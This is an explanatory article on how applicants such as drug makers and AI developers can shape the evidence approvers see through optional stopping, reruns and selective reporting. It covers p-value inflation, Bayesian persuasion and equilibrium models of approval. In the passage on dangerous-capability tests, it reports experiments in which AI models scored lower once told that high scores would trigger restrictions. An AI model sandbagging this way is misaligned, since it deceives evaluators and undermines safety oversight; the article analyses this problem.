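# Optional stopping and repeated testing by applicants who seek approval

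## How an applicant can shape the evidence an approver sees

Drug companies, medical device makers and, more recently, artificial intelligence (AI) developers often need approval before they can release a product, and they usually run or pay for the tests that approval is based on. The applicant is the party that does the testing and gains from approval, and the approver is the party that decides. An applicant can often look at the results so far and decide whether to continue testing, which statisticians call optional stopping. It may also be able to repeat a test or choose which results to submit. Economists and statisticians have studied how this freedom affects the approver's mistakes and what rules an approver could set in response.

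Drug approval is the most familiar case. To sell a new drug in the United States, a company must give the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) substantial evidence that the drug works, which by law means evidence from adequate and well-controlled investigations. The company proposes which patients to enroll, what dose to give them, what to compare the drug with and which outcome will count as success. FDA's draft guidance *Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness for Human Drug and Biological Products* (2026) lists these choices among the things that make evidence stronger or weaker. The number of trials matters too. In February 2026 two top officials announced that FDA would require only one by default, as Al-Faruque (2026) reported in *Experts react to FDA’s shift to single pivotal trials for most drugs*.

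With AI it is less obvious who the approver is. According to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have each adopted a framework with capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which the company must strengthen its security and deployment controls. A developer tests, for example, how much a new model could help someone build a biological weapon, and the result determines which safeguards the model needs before release. Under a company's own framework, the applicant and the approver may both work for that company, though their goals may differ. A regulator could also be the approver.

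### The applicant's choices

The last column of this table matters most because an approver can make allowance for the choices it sees but can only guess at the rest.

| Choice | What the applicant does | Can the approver see it? |
|---|---|---|
| Stop early | Ends the test once the results suffice | Yes, if the planned length is on file. Otherwise the test looks as if it had always been that short |
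| Continue | Adds patients or test questions after a weak result | Yes, if the approver knows the plan or the total amount of testing |
| Rerun | Runs the same test again on the same product or model | Only if the applicant must register or report each run |
| Leave out runs | Reports some runs and drops the others | No, unless a register or a witness exposes the gap |
| Submit another version | Offers a new dose or formulation, or a different saved version of an AI model | It sees the version submitted, but not necessarily those the applicant tried and dropped |
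| Apply again | Returns after a rejection | Yes, if it goes back to the same approver |

An approver would like to know which tests the applicant ran, to see every result, and to be sure that nobody can forge one. Arieli and Stewart (2026) separate these three conditions in *Bayesian Persuasion without Commitment*. The choices in the table threaten the first two but not the third. Dai, Fudenberg and Pei (2026) note in *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure* that forgery does happen, but it is less common than hiding or delaying results and usually brings harsher penalties.

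Drug regulation makes some of the testing visible. Companies must submit the design of a drug trial to FDA ahead of time, and the major medical journals consider a randomized trial only if its organizers registered it publicly before enrolling anyone. Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011), in *Bayesian Persuasion*, give both rules as examples of testing that an outsider can follow. In its draft guidance *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drug and Biological Products* (2026), FDA also asks for a success criterion for each interim look at the data. Henry and Ottaviani (2019), in *Research and the Approval Process*, point out that even if the applicant sees the results privately, the outcome is the same as with public results, so long as the applicant can prove the results it reports and the approver knows how long the research lasted. If a company tested for two years but reports only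 one year of data, the approver can tell that it withheld results.

Rules requiring trial results to be reported are not well enforced. Dai and colleagues cite a count in which results were reported within the one-year limit for only 40.9% of the trials with results due in 2018 and 2019. Late results were not necessarily hidden, and the count does not show how many of them were unfavorable. They also describe two more troubling cases. Merck delayed releasing data from post-approval trials that linked its painkiller Vioxx to heart problems. According to legal filings, GSK concealed trial evidence that its antidepressant Paxil could induce suicidal thoughts in teenagers.

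FDA wants companies to submit both supporting and conflicting evidence, and it warns that one sound trial showing no effect can cast doubt on a drug's positive trials. This helps only with trials FDA knows about. A second clinical trial is hard to hide because it needs new patients, clinics and usually a good deal of time, whereas rerunning a test on an AI model takes some computing time and may leave no trace outside the company.

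In tests for dangerous capabilities, the favorable result is a low score. Unlike a drug company, which overstates what its drug can do by reporting the best of five trials, a developer that reports the weakest of five runs understates what its model can do. A developer can also get a low score by testing badly. Drawing out a model's best performance, which testers call elicitation, takes work such as trying different prompts, training the model further and giving it tools. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) reports that one developer promises this work whenever preliminary tests cannot rule out a hazardous capability, but offers no evidence that its efforts would match those of a real attacker. The model may also lower its own score. In some experiments, AI models scored lower than usual after researchers told them that high scores would trigger restrictions, according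 to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026).

Drug regulators face a milder version of this problem in non-inferiority trials, which aim to show that a new drug is not much worse than an old one. FDA observes that success in such a trial could mean either that both drugs worked or that neither did.

### Beliefs and errors in a small example

A numerical example makes it possible to count the approver's mistakes. A product is either good or bad. The approver's prior, the probability it gives to "good" before any testing, is 1/2. A good product passes the test with probability 3/4, a bad one with probability 1/4. (For an AI model, "good" would mean that it lacks the dangerous capability, and a pass would be a low score.)

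Once a result is in, the approver revises its prior into a posterior, the probability that the product is good given that result. Bayes' rule fixes how. It is simplest in terms of odds, the probability of "good" divided by the probability of "bad":

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the observed result for a good product divided by its probability for a bad one. A pass has a ratio of (3/4)/(1/4) = 3, so it raises the odds from 1 to 3 and the belief from 1/2 to 3/4. A fail has a ratio of 1/3, so it lowers the belief from 1/2 to 1/4. Henry and Ottaviani work with the logarithm of the odds, which turns the multiplication into addition. Each pass adds ln 3 and each fail subtracts ln 3, so one of each leaves the approver's belief unchanged.

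The approver gains 1 from approving a good product, loses 3 from approving a bad one, and gets 0 if it rejects. If it believes the product is good with probability *q*, approval is worth *q* − 3(1 − *q*) = 4*q* − 3 on average. It approves when *q* is at least 3/4, the break-even belief. The applicant gains 1 from approval whether the product is good or bad. Arieli and Stewart use the same prior and payoffs for a buyer deciding whether to adopt a product.

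Real regulators can reason this way too. The FDA allows a company to define success as a high enough posterior probability that the drug's effect exceeds some minimum. It says one way to choose the cutoff is to weigh the loss from approving an ineffective drug against the loss from rejecting an effective one.

With a single test, the approver approves after a pass and rejects after a fail. Approved good products make up 3/8 of the total and approved bad products make up 1/8, so half of all products are approved. The approver's average payoff is 3/8 − 3 × 1/8 = 0, so in this example it does no better than if it rejected every product without testing.

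The test in the example makes two kinds of mistake. It passes one bad product in four, which is a false approval (type I error), and fails one good product in four, which is a false rejection (type II error). Regulators work with such error rates more often than with beliefs. They start from a null hypothesis, which here is that the product is bad and in a drug trial is typically that the drug has no effect. The p-value is the probability, if the null hypothesis is true, of a result at least as favorable as the one observed. A pass in the example has a p-value of 1/4, which no drug regulator would accept. FDA's usual cutoff is 0.025, counting only results in the drug's favor, so a useless drug has at most a 1 in 40 chance of passing a properly run trial.

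"False positive" can mean the share of bad products that pass or the share of passing products that are bad, and FDA distinguishes the two. Both happen to be 1/4 in the example. If only one product in four were good, the test would still pass a quarter of the bad ones, but half of the products that passed would be bad.

At realistic values, the share of passing drugs that don't work can be much larger than the trial's cutoff. If a trial has a cutoff of 0.025 and a power of 90% (the probability that a working drug passes), a pass has a likelihood ratio of 0.9/0.025 = 36. If one candidate drug in ten works, the odds that a passing drug works are 36/9 = 4, so one passing drug in five is useless. Among drugs that also pass a second, independent trial to the same standard, fewer than one in a hundred are useless. FDA accordingly says that a single trial at 0.025 may not be enough when the prior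 probability of success is low.

These calculations assume that the approver knows how many tests the applicant ran to get the result and why the testing stopped. An ordinary p-value is valid only if the applicant fixed the testing plan beforehand, but e-values, a newer measure of evidence, remain valid no matter when the testing stops.

### The best test an applicant could design

The applicant in the example could not change the test. Kamenica and Gentzkow considered a much stronger applicant, which can design any test it likes but must commit to it. Commitment is the ability to fix a rule in advance and keep to it even when it becomes inconvenient. Here it means that the approver knows the test's design and learns the true result.

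"Bayesian Persuasion" (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) gives the example of a prosecutor facing a judge who believes that 30% of defendants are guilty and convicts whenever guilt is at least as likely as innocence. An investigation that always uncovered the truth would lead to convictions in 30% of cases. The prosecutor does better with an investigation that points to guilt for every guilty defendant and for three in seven innocent ones. When it points to guilt, the chance of guilt is one half, so the judge convicts. She convicts 60% of defendants, even though she knows that 70% are innocent and that the prosecutor designed the investigation to get convictions.

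In the running example, the best design passes every good product and one third of the bad ones. Passing products are then 1/2 + 1/6 = 2/3 of the total, and the belief after a pass is (1/2)/(2/3) = 3/4, just enough for approval. No design can do better, because the approver's posterior must on average equal its prior of 1/2. If it approves only at beliefs of 3/4 or more, then 3/4 times the approved share cannot exceed 1/2, so the share cannot exceed 2/3. In Henry and Ottaviani's general formula, the approved share is the prior divided by the break-even belief.

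| Test | Share of products approved | Bad products approved | Good products rejected | Approver's average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One run of the given test | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 0 |
| A test that always reveals the truth | 1/2 | none | none | 1/2 |
| The applicant's best design | 2/3 | 1/3 | none | 0 |

A perfect test would be worth 1/2 to the approver. The test the applicant designs is worth nothing to the approver, even though it never rejects a good product, because it also passes so many bad ones that the approver only breaks even by approving.

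Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that no way of communicating with less commitment gives the applicant more. An applicant that hides runs or chooses when to stop therefore cannot raise the average approval rate above 2/3, provided the approver understands what the applicant might be doing and draws the right conclusions. The limit no longer holds if the approver takes a pass at face value.

Kamenica and Gentzkow argue that their commitment assumption is weaker than it seems. After a pass the applicant already has its approval, and after a fail the approver is certain that the product is bad, so more testing would not help. The applicant could even be free to withhold results, as long as the approver knows which test it chose and can verify whatever it is shown. The assumption that the approver knows the test is harder to drop. Dai and colleagues start from this weakness, since a company can bind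 itself to one registered trial and still run others in private. A real company also cannot order a trial that passes exactly one third of useless drugs, but it can choose when to stop an ordinary one. The study of that choice goes back to the statistician Abraham Wald, who worked on the problem of when to stop sampling and decide.

Approvers can also commit, and in the United States their power to do so grew in stages. Henry and Ottaviani describe an early period in which companies could market a drug whenever they liked, leaving doctors and patients to judge it. After a 1938 law, the FDA gradually gained the power to demand more evidence when it was not satisfied. Amendments in 1962 strengthened its control further, and Henry and Ottaviani treat the modern agency as able to commit to an approval standard before the research begins.

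## What optional stopping does to error rates and to beliefs

Suppose an approver accepts any application with a p-value below 0.05 and never asks why the testing stopped when it did. A company with a useless drug could analyze its data after every batch of patients and stop as soon as p fell below 0.05. With a single analysis at the end, it would have a 5% chance of such a result, and each extra analysis gives it another opportunity to get one.

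### Repeated looks at a fixed cutoff

Repeated looks raise the rate of false approvals by less than the sum of their separate error rates, because each look includes all the earlier data. gsDesign's *Group sequential design theory and notation in brief*, part of the manual for a program that plans clinical trials, works through a one-sided test at the 0.025 level with looks after 100, 200, 300, 400 and 500 observations. The first look contributes 2.5 percentage points of false approvals, the second adds 1.7 and the fifth adds 0.8. The total is 7.1%, nearly three times the nominal 2.5%.

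Pocock (1978), in *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules*, gave the totals for a two-sided test, which counts a difference in either direction, when the looks come at equal intervals and the two treatments are equally good.

| Number of looks | Chance of at least one p-value below 0.05 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 2 | 8% |
| 3 | 11% |
| 5 | 14% |
| 10 | 19% |
| 20 | 25% |
| 50 | 32% |
| 100 | 37% |
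| 1,000 | 53% |
| Unlimited | 100% |

About half of these false findings would favor the new treatment, so the 14% at five looks agrees with gsDesign's 7.1%. *Interim Analyses of Survival Data in Cancer Clinical Trials* (Skovlund, 1998) also reports about 14% for five looks, in simulated trials that measured how long patients lived.

The error rate depends on the kind of data. Armitage, McPherson and Rowe tabulated such rates in 1969, and the Statistics in Seattle blog post *Weekend at Bernoulli’s* (2014) reproduced their figures for yes-or-no outcomes by simulation. When the data were tested after every observation, up to 100 observations, the error rate was about 23%. For continuous measurements it is 37%, according to *Interim analyses of data as they accumulate in laboratory experimentation*. The rate is lower for yes-or-no outcomes because they allow only certain p-values. Five successes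 in a row have a two-sided p-value of 0.0625, so no result can fall below 0.05 before the sixth observation, and at most later looks the actual chance of a false finding is somewhat under 5%.

Cancer researchers in the 1970s repeatedly analyzed results while their trials were still running. Pocock sent questionnaires to the investigators of 50 randomly chosen trials and got 40 back. In 33 of those trials the investigators had done this, most often every four to six months. Of the 38 who answered a question about stopping rules, 22 had no such rule. The typical trial needed more than four years to enroll its patients. Looking every six months for four years makes eight looks, which would put the error rate between 14% and 19%.

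The usual remedy is a stricter cutoff at every look. Pocock's cutoff is 0.0158 for five looks and about 0.01 for ten. The James Lind Library's *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson's 1974 article on sequential analysis* recounts that McPherson had reached nearly the same figure for ten looks in 1974. Pocock tried the five-look cutoff on data from a trial of two drug combinations for advanced lymphoma. At the last look, the p-value was between 0.0158 and 0.05. A company that reported only this analysis would have had a significant result, but an approver that knew about the other four looks would have called it inconclusive.

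With no limit on the number of looks, the company is certain to succeed eventually. The test statistic is the total deviation from what the null hypothesis predicts, divided by its standard error. When the sample grows a hundredfold, the old data make up only a small part of the new statistic, and its correlation with the old one is √(1/100), or 0.1. The company therefore gets an almost independent 5% chance each time its data multiply by a hundred, and it can keep collecting data until one of these chances succeeds. The same is true for any fixed cutoff above zero, such as 0.001.

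Few companies could enroll patients on that scale, but online experiments come closer. *Always Valid Inference* (2015) deals with companies that compare two versions of a web page while watching the results arrive. It simulated several ways of deciding when to stop, and under all of them the error rate was more than double the promised rate by 10,000 observations.

*Type I Error Rates are Not Usually Inflated* (2023) disputes the word "inflation", arguing that each separate test keeps its own 5% error rate however many others surround it. A 20-sided die has a 64% chance of showing an 8 at least once in 20 throws, but the chance on any one throw is still 1 in 20. This is right about a researcher who makes a claim about one particular test. But an approver that grants approval after *any* successful look needs to know the chance of at least one false success, which corresponds to the 64% in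 the die example.

### An approver that sees every result

If the approver instead sees every result and revises its belief by Bayes' rule, a pass and a failure cancel out in the running example. Its belief then depends only on the lead, which is the number of passes minus the number of failures. The belief is 1/10 at a lead of −2, 1/4 at −1, 3/4 at 1 and 9/10 at 2.

This belief does not depend on why the applicant stopped. Suppose the approver sees a failure followed by two passes. The applicant might have planned three tests from the start, or might have intended to stop as soon as passes outnumbered failures. A good product produces this sequence with probability 1/4 × 3/4 × 3/4 = 9/64 and a bad one with probability 3/64. The ratio is 3 under either plan, so the belief is 3/4.

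The p-value does depend on the plan. A bad product passes at least two of three tests with probability 10/64, or 0.16. It has more passes than failures at some point within three tests with probability 19/64, or 0.30.

*Optional Stopping with Bayes Factors* (Hendriksen, de Heide and Grünwald, 2020) gives a short proof that the odds that a product is good, given the results, do not depend on the stopping rule. If the rule depends only on the results, the probability of stopping at this point, given those results, is 1 whether the product is good or bad, so it cancels out of Bayes' rule. The proof does not hold if the applicant stops because of something else it knows about the product, or hides some of its runs.

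The approver's belief also cannot drift upward on average. Before the first test, a pass and a failure are equally likely. A pass moves the belief to 3/4 and a failure moves it to 1/4, so the average is 1/2, the same as the starting belief. If the first result is a failure, the probability that the next test gives a pass is 1/4 × 3/4 + 3/4 × 1/4 = 3/8. The belief then moves from 1/4 to 1/2 with probability 3/8 or to 1/10 with probability 5/8, so the average is still 1/4.

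This holds for any test, because the average posterior is

Σ P(result) × P(good given result) = Σ P(good and result) = P(good).

Mathematicians call a quantity with this property a martingale. Further changes in belief would average zero, so the expected belief when testing ends equals the prior, whatever rule the applicant uses to stop. This holds even if testing can go on forever, because beliefs stay between 0 and 1. The average covers good and bad products in the proportions the approver expects. For bad products alone, the average belief falls as testing continues.

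### The applicant that stops one pass ahead

Now suppose tests cost nothing and the applicant tests until passes exceed failures by one. The approver's belief is then exactly 3/4, the break-even belief, and it approves.

A good product always reaches a lead of 1 eventually, because it gains half a pass of lead per test on average. We can find the probability for a bad product by considering all the sequences of results that end when the lead first reaches 1. Each sequence has one more pass than it has failures, so it is three times as likely for a good product as for a bad one. The probabilities of these sequences add up to 1 for a good product, so they add up to 1/3 for a bad one. The other two thirds of bad products never get ahead, however long the applicant tests them.

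The applicant might also give up at some point, such as two net failures, where the belief is 1/10. If it gets approval in a share *s* of cases, the average belief when testing stops is 3/4 × *s* + 1/10 × (1 − *s*). This average must equal the prior of 1/2, so *s* = 8/13. Three quarters of the approved products are good, so 12/13 of good products and 4/13 of bad ones get approval.

| When the applicant stops | Good products approved | Bad products approved | Share of all products approved |
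|---|---|---|---|
| After one test | 3/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| One pass ahead, or after three tests | 57/64 | 19/64 | 19/32 |
| One pass ahead, or two failures behind | 12/13 | 4/13 | 8/13 |
| One pass ahead, with no limit | 1 | 1/3 | 2/3 |

In every row, three quarters of the approved products are good and the approver's average payoff is zero. Optional stopping raises the false approval rate from 25% to 33%, but raises the approval rate for good products by the same factor. With no limit on testing, the applicant wins approval with probability two thirds, the maximum that Kamenica and Gentzkow derived for an applicant free to design its own test.

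Getting close to that takes little testing. If the applicant quits at two net failures, the average number of tests is 20/13 for a good product and 28/13 for a bad one, or fewer than two overall.

Optional stopping deprives the approver of information without misleading it. If every applicant had to run exactly two tests, the approver would approve only after two passes, at a belief of 9/10. It would approve 9/16 of good products and 1/16 of bad ones, for an average payoff of 1/2 × 9/16 − 3 × 1/2 × 1/16 = 3/16. An applicant that can stop after one pass never runs the second test, so the approver is left with a belief of 3/4, at which approval has an average payoff of zero.

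### The dispute over stopping rules

The principle that a stopping rule should not affect the conclusion goes back to the statistician George Barnard in the 1940s. Leonard Savage heard it from Barnard in 1952 and thought it scandalous that anyone in the profession could hold it. A decade later Savage was its best-known defender, and said he could scarcely believe some people still resisted it. The exchange appears in *The Foundations of Statistical Inference*, a discussion among statisticians published in 1962.

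Savage's defense used an urn that behaves exactly like the test in the running example. The urn holds either three red balls and one black or three black and one red. An experimenter who wants to convince others that it is mostly red keeps drawing balls, putting each one back, until the likelihood ratio exceeds 10, which takes three more red draws than black. If the urn is really mostly black, the probability that the experimenter never reaches that ratio is 26/27. In general, the probability of ever raising the odds on a false hypothesis tenfold is at most 1/10, a case of Ville's inequality.

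Peter Armitage agreed that likelihood ratios do not depend on the stopping rule, but counted this against Bayesian methods. He said that if an investigator deliberately stops once the data have departed far enough from a hypothesis, "Thou shalt be misled if thou dost not know that." He also asked whether a determined experimenter could move a posterior probability as far as they liked, as they can with a p-value.

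Savage answered no, with a qualification. An approver might have a broad prior, centered on zero, for a drug's effect. If the effect is negative, the chance that the company ever raises the approver's odds on a positive effect tenfold is at most 1/10, averaged over all the negative effects the approver considers possible. But if the effect is only very slightly below zero, a company that keeps testing is almost sure to succeed. Savage replied that the approver had started out confident that the effect was not so close to zero.

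David Cox objected to this confidence. After a very large trial, the only plausible possibilities may be that the effect is zero or that it lies in a narrow band around zero, and a broad prior gives that band almost no weight. Cox thought this partly prejudged the issue. Barnard, meanwhile, still thought the stopping rule irrelevant when choosing between fully specified hypotheses, as in the urn, but he now thought it relevant when there is only one hypothesis to check and no definite alternative. If someone tested for extrasensory perception until the result reached a significance level of one in ten thousand, Barnard would consider how long that took.

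In *Reasoning to a Foregone Conclusion* (1996), Kadane, Schervish and Seidenfeld asked when a Bayesian could design an experiment certain to raise the probability of a hypothesis. This is impossible with ordinary probabilities, because the average probability after the experiment must equal the prior. Their exceptions involve probabilities that add up properly over finitely many possibilities but not over infinitely many.

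Flat priors, which spread belief evenly over an infinite line, cause similar trouble, and Armitage was right to worry about them. With such a prior and normally distributed data, the posterior probability that a drug's effect is positive equals one minus the one-sided p-value. A company whose drug has exactly no effect can then raise the approver's probability of a positive effect to 97.5% as surely as it can get p down to 0.025.

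The argument revived when psychologists began to replace p-values with Bayes factors. A Bayes factor is a likelihood ratio in which one or both hypotheses cover many possible effect sizes, averaged according to a prior. Jeffrey Rouder argued in 2014 that optional stopping was no problem for Bayesians, and supported this with simulations. De Heide and Grünwald (2018) repeated one of his simulations in *Why optional stopping is a problem for Bayesians*. The null hypothesis was an average effect of zero, and under the alternative the computer drew the effect from a standard normal distribution. In Rouder's version with optional stopping, each experiment continued until the odds reached 10 to 1 either way or there were 25 observations. The resulting odds were calibrated, meaning that among 40,000 simulated experiments, those that ended with odds of, say, 5 to 1 for an effect came from the alternative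 about five times as often as from the null.

In the same setup, a fixed p-value cutoff is much easier to exploit than a fixed odds threshold. A two-sided p-value of exactly 0.05 gives odds of about 1.7 to 1 in favor of an effect after 10 observations, but about 15 to 1 against one after 10,000. An applicant that keeps going until p falls below 0.05 therefore needs less and less evidence as its sample grows, while an applicant that must reach given odds needs the same evidence at any sample size. Cox's objection applies to the 15 to 1 figure, which depends on how thinly the prior spreads its weight near zero.

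De Heide and Grünwald object that Rouder drew the true effects from the same prior used in the calculation. They tried a popular default test, which assumes that effect sizes follow a Cauchy distribution, a bell-like curve with very heavy tails. Taken literally, this prior can imply more than a one-in-twenty chance that a new fertilizer will make two-meter corn grow six meters taller. Researchers use it because it is convenient and has good mathematical properties, but few would bet on it. When De Heide and Grünwald instead fixed the true effect at a modest value, the reported odds were somewhat off with a fixed sample size and much further off with optional stopping. Experiments that stopped early reported odds well above the true ones.

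Other default priors depend on the design of the study, such as its sample size. The argument fails for these priors because changing the stopping rule can change the prior, and therefore the posterior, even when the data are the same. The exception is a class of priors for quantities that both hypotheses share and nobody is trying to learn about, such as the spread of the measurements. With the right prior for these, the odds stay calibrated whatever the true spread is.

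Hendriksen and colleagues trace much of the disagreement to three different claims people make when they say Bayesian methods can handle optional stopping: that the posterior does not depend on the stopping rule, that the odds are calibrated, and that the false positive rate stays below a limit. They prove versions of all three but conclude that performance in practice depends on the models, the priors and the purpose of the analysis. Savage's theorem and the simulations against Rouder are both correct. The open question for an approver is how far it trusts its own prior. De Heide and Grünwald acknowledge work showing that a default Bayes factor with optional stopping can still do better than a standard p-value test.

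### When the approver's prior is wrong

We can use the running example to distinguish two kinds of mistake. In both cases, the approver keeps its original assumptions and approves at a lead of one.

| What is really true | When the applicant stops | Share of approved products that are good | Approver's average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| The approver is right | After one test | 3/4 | 0 |
| | One pass ahead, no limit | 3/4 | 0 |
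| Only a quarter of products are good | After one test | 1/2 | −3/8 |
| | One pass ahead, no limit | 1/2 | −1/2 |
| Bad products pass half the time | After one test | 3/5 | −3/8 |
| | One pass ahead, no limit | 1/2 | −1 |

If the approver is too optimistic about how many products are good, its odds that a product is good are too high by a factor of 3 at every lead. Optional stopping gets more products approved, so the approver loses more, even though the approved products are no worse.

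A mistake about how often bad products pass the test does more damage. If they pass half the time, their lead wanders up and down with no tendency to fall, so it eventually reaches one and every bad product gets approved. Raising the standard to a lead of three or ten would not help against an applicant with unlimited free tests, since the lead eventually reaches those values too. Savage's limit of one in ten for a false hypothesis does not hold here because it assumes that the approver knows how often a bad product passes.

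This approver could still protect itself by following Barnard's advice about the extrasensory perception experiment and looking at how many tests the applicant ran. A pass on the first test has a true likelihood ratio of 1.5 in favor of a good product. If the applicant needed three tests to get one pass ahead, the true ratio is only 1.125, and if it needed five, the ratio is 0.84, which favors a bad product. The approver treats all three records as identical because each ends with a lead of one.

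## Equilibrium models in which every result is public

So far the approver in the running example has approved as soon as its belief reached 3/4, which left it no better off than if it had rejected everything. It could ask for stronger evidence, but tests usually cost money, and an applicant facing a higher standard may give up on products that would eventually have met it. Economists have modeled this tradeoff as a game in which each side responds as well as it can to the other. The simplest versions assume that everyone sees every test result.

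### One statistician who pays and decides

These models start from a problem that Wald published in 1945. A statistician has to accept or reject something of uncertain quality and can buy observations, one at a time, to make a mistake less likely. The best policy is to accept once the statistician's belief that the quality is good rises to an upper limit, reject once it falls to a lower limit, and keep buying observations in between.

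In the running example, suppose each test costs 0.1 and one person receives both sides' payoffs and pays for the tests. Approving a good product is then worth 1 + 1 = 2, and approving a bad one is worth 1 − 3 = −2. The best policy is to approve at a lead of 2 (two more passes than failures) and reject at a lead of −2. At a lead of 1, continuing to test is better because it is worth 1.08 on average, compared with 1 for approving immediately. At a lead of 2, approving is better because it is worth 1.60 on average, compared with 1.52 for continuing. The policy is worth 0.48 on average before any testing, and it approves 90% of good products and 10% of bad ones.

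### The applicant pays and the approver decides

Henry and Ottaviani split Wald's statistician into two players. The applicant pays for research and can quit, while the approver makes the decision. Results arrive continuously instead of one test at a time. A running total of the evidence drifts upward at rate μ if the product is good and downward at the same rate if it is bad, with random noise added. As with the lead in the running example, a higher total means a higher belief.

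Research costs the applicant *c* per unit of time. Both sides discount the future at rate *r*, so a payoff after time *T* is worth e^(−*rT*) times as much as the same payoff today. As in the running example, approval is worth a fixed amount *v* to the applicant, whatever the product's quality.

Suppose the approver approves at belief *S* and the applicant quits at belief *s*. At a belief *q* between the two, the applicant's expected payoff is

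u(*q*) = Ψ(*q*) × *v* − [1 − Ψ(*q*) − ψ(*q*)] × *c*/*r*

Here Ψ(*q*) is the probability that the belief reaches *S* before *s*, discounted for the time this takes, and ψ(*q*) is the discounted probability that it reaches *s* first. The first term is the expected present value of approval. The present value of paying for research forever is *c*/*r*, and the bracket reduces it because research ends once the belief reaches either limit. If both limits were so far away that research practically never ended, Ψ and ψ would be close to zero and the applicant would pay almost the full *c*/*r*.

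The applicant chooses the quitting point *s*. A lower *s* gives a product with poor early results more time to recover, but the applicant pays for more research. The applicant sets *s* where these two effects balance. In an appendix, Henry and Ottaviani prove that the best *s* does not depend on the current belief, so the applicant has no reason to revise it as results come in. They also show that the best *s* rises with *S*, so a stricter approver makes the applicant quit sooner.

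The running example shows why. Suppose a test costs the applicant 0.1 and the first one fails. Another test would bring the lead back to 0 with probability 3/8, and a second failure would make the applicant quit. If the approver requires a lead of 1, a lead of 0 is worth 0.43 to the applicant. The test is then worth 3/8 × 0.43 = 0.16, more than it costs. If the approver requires a lead of 2, a lead of 0 is worth only 0.20 because approval is further away. The test is then worth 0.075, less than it costs, so the applicant quits.

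### Three arrangements

In Henry and Ottaviani's first arrangement, informer authority, the applicant may ask for approval only once, and the approver must answer yes or no. The approver says yes whenever the belief is at or above its break-even level. Further evidence wouldn't help the applicant, so it asks as soon as the belief reaches that level. It quits if the belief falls to a lower threshold, which it chooses as its best response to the approver's standard. If research costs and discounting both shrink to zero, the applicant never quits and does as well as Kamenica and Gentzkow's applicant.

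In the second arrangement, neither side can commit. The approver can answer "not yet", and the applicant can then do more research or quit. At the break-even belief, approval is worth zero on average, so the approver loses nothing by waiting and may learn something. It therefore applies a higher standard. Because the applicant pays for the research, the approver's only reason to stop waiting is the loss from delaying a product that is probably good, and this loss grows as the evidence for the product gets stronger.

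The applicant responds to the higher standard by quitting sooner. Waiting then becomes less useful to the approver, because it discovers fewer bad products before the applicant quits, so it sets a somewhat lower standard than it would if the applicant never quit. In equilibrium, both the approval standard and the quitting point are higher than when the applicant can ask only once.

In the third arrangement, the approver fixes a standard before research begins and keeps to it. The model does not let this standard change with the evidence. Henry and Ottaviani show that the approver commits to a lower standard than it would apply without commitment, but one still above its break-even belief. At the no-commitment standard, the approver has already balanced the value of more evidence against the delay, so lowering the standard slightly barely reduces its payoff. But the lower standard leads the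 applicant to keep testing products that have had bad results, and the approver benefits from this extra research without paying for it.

Once the belief reaches the promised standard, the approver would prefer to break its promise and ask for more evidence. An applicant that expected this would quit as early as it does without commitment. The best promise also depends on the prior. If a product looks promising from the start, the applicant is less likely to reach its quitting point, so the approver gains less from leniency and sets a stricter standard.

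### Higher standards in the running example

Suppose first that tests are free and the approver commits to approving only at a lead of 2, where it believes the product is good with probability 9/10. A good product still reaches that lead eventually, but a bad one now reaches it with probability 1/9 instead of 1/3, because a lead of 2 is nine times as likely for a good product as for a bad one. The approver's average gain rises from 0 to 1/2 − 3 × 1/2 × 1/9 = 1/3. Each further increase of 1 in the required lead divides the probability of a false approval by three, so the gain approaches 1/2, the value of a perfect test.

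When tests cost money, the applicant also has a quitting point. Brocas and Carrillo (2005), in *A Theory of Influence*, worked out the chance of approval for this case. If the prior is *p*, the approver approves at *S* and the applicant quits at *s*, then

P(approval) = (*p* − *s*)/(*S* − *s*)

For a good product, this is multiplied by *S*/*p*, and for a bad one by (1 − *S*)/(1 − *p*). The accuracy of a single test does not appear in the formula. More accurate tests bring the belief to one of the two limits sooner, but they do not change which limit it is likely to reach first. (This ignores the fact that a belief moves in steps and can overshoot a limit.)

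The next table applies the formula to tests that cost the applicant 0.1 each, with no discounting.

| Lead the approver requires | Lead at which the applicant quits | Good products approved | Bad products approved | Applicant's average gain | Approver's average gain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −2 | 92.3% | 30.8% | 0.43 | 0 | 0.43 |
| 2 | −1 | 69.2% | 7.7% | 0.20 | 0.23 | 0.43 |
| 3 | −1 | 67.5% | 2.5% | 0.09 | 0.30 | 0.39 |
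| 4 | −1 | 66.9% | 0.8% | 0.01 | 0.32 | 0.33 |
| 5 | Never starts | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The first row shows the outcome when the applicant may ask only once. An approver that can commit chooses a lead of 4, the highest standard at which the applicant still finds testing worthwhile. Without discounting, an approver that cannot commit has no reason to stop asking for more, because its gain rises with the standard for any given quitting point. But an applicant that expects it to hold out for a lead of 5 runs no tests.

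The reason for leniency is clearer when tests are cheaper. If a test costs 0.01, the committed approver's best choice is to require a lead of 7, and the applicant quits at −4. If the approver required a lead of 8, the applicant would quit at −3, and the share of good products approved would fall from 98.8% to 96.3%. Because a lead of 7 already prevents nearly all false approvals, the stricter standard would reduce the approver's gain from 0.493 to 0.481.

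### Which arrangement does the most good

Henry and Ottaviani rank the arrangements by the sum of both sides' payoffs, which is what Wald's statistician would maximize. If research is free and nobody discounts the future, approver commitment is best. The approver can demand near certainty and the applicant will supply it, so there are no false approvals or false rejections. Informer authority also avoids false rejections in this case but allows too many false approvals.

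Research costs can reverse this ranking. When research is costly, every arrangement rejects too many good products, because the applicant pays for the tests and ignores what the approver would gain from them. Informer authority has the fewest false rejections, since its low standard keeps the applicant testing longest. An approver with more power also rejects products that are worth approving overall, because it ignores the applicant's gain. Informer authority therefore produces a higher total than approver commitment when research costs are above some level, or at any level of research cost if both sides are impatient enough.

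The running example follows the same pattern. When a test costs 0.01, the total is 0.88 if the approver commits to its preferred standard and 0.63 if the applicant may ask only once. At 0.1, it is 0.33 with commitment and 0.43 without, both below the 0.48 that Wald's statistician achieves. Commitment leads to too few approvals, while informer authority lets through three times as many bad products as the statistician would.

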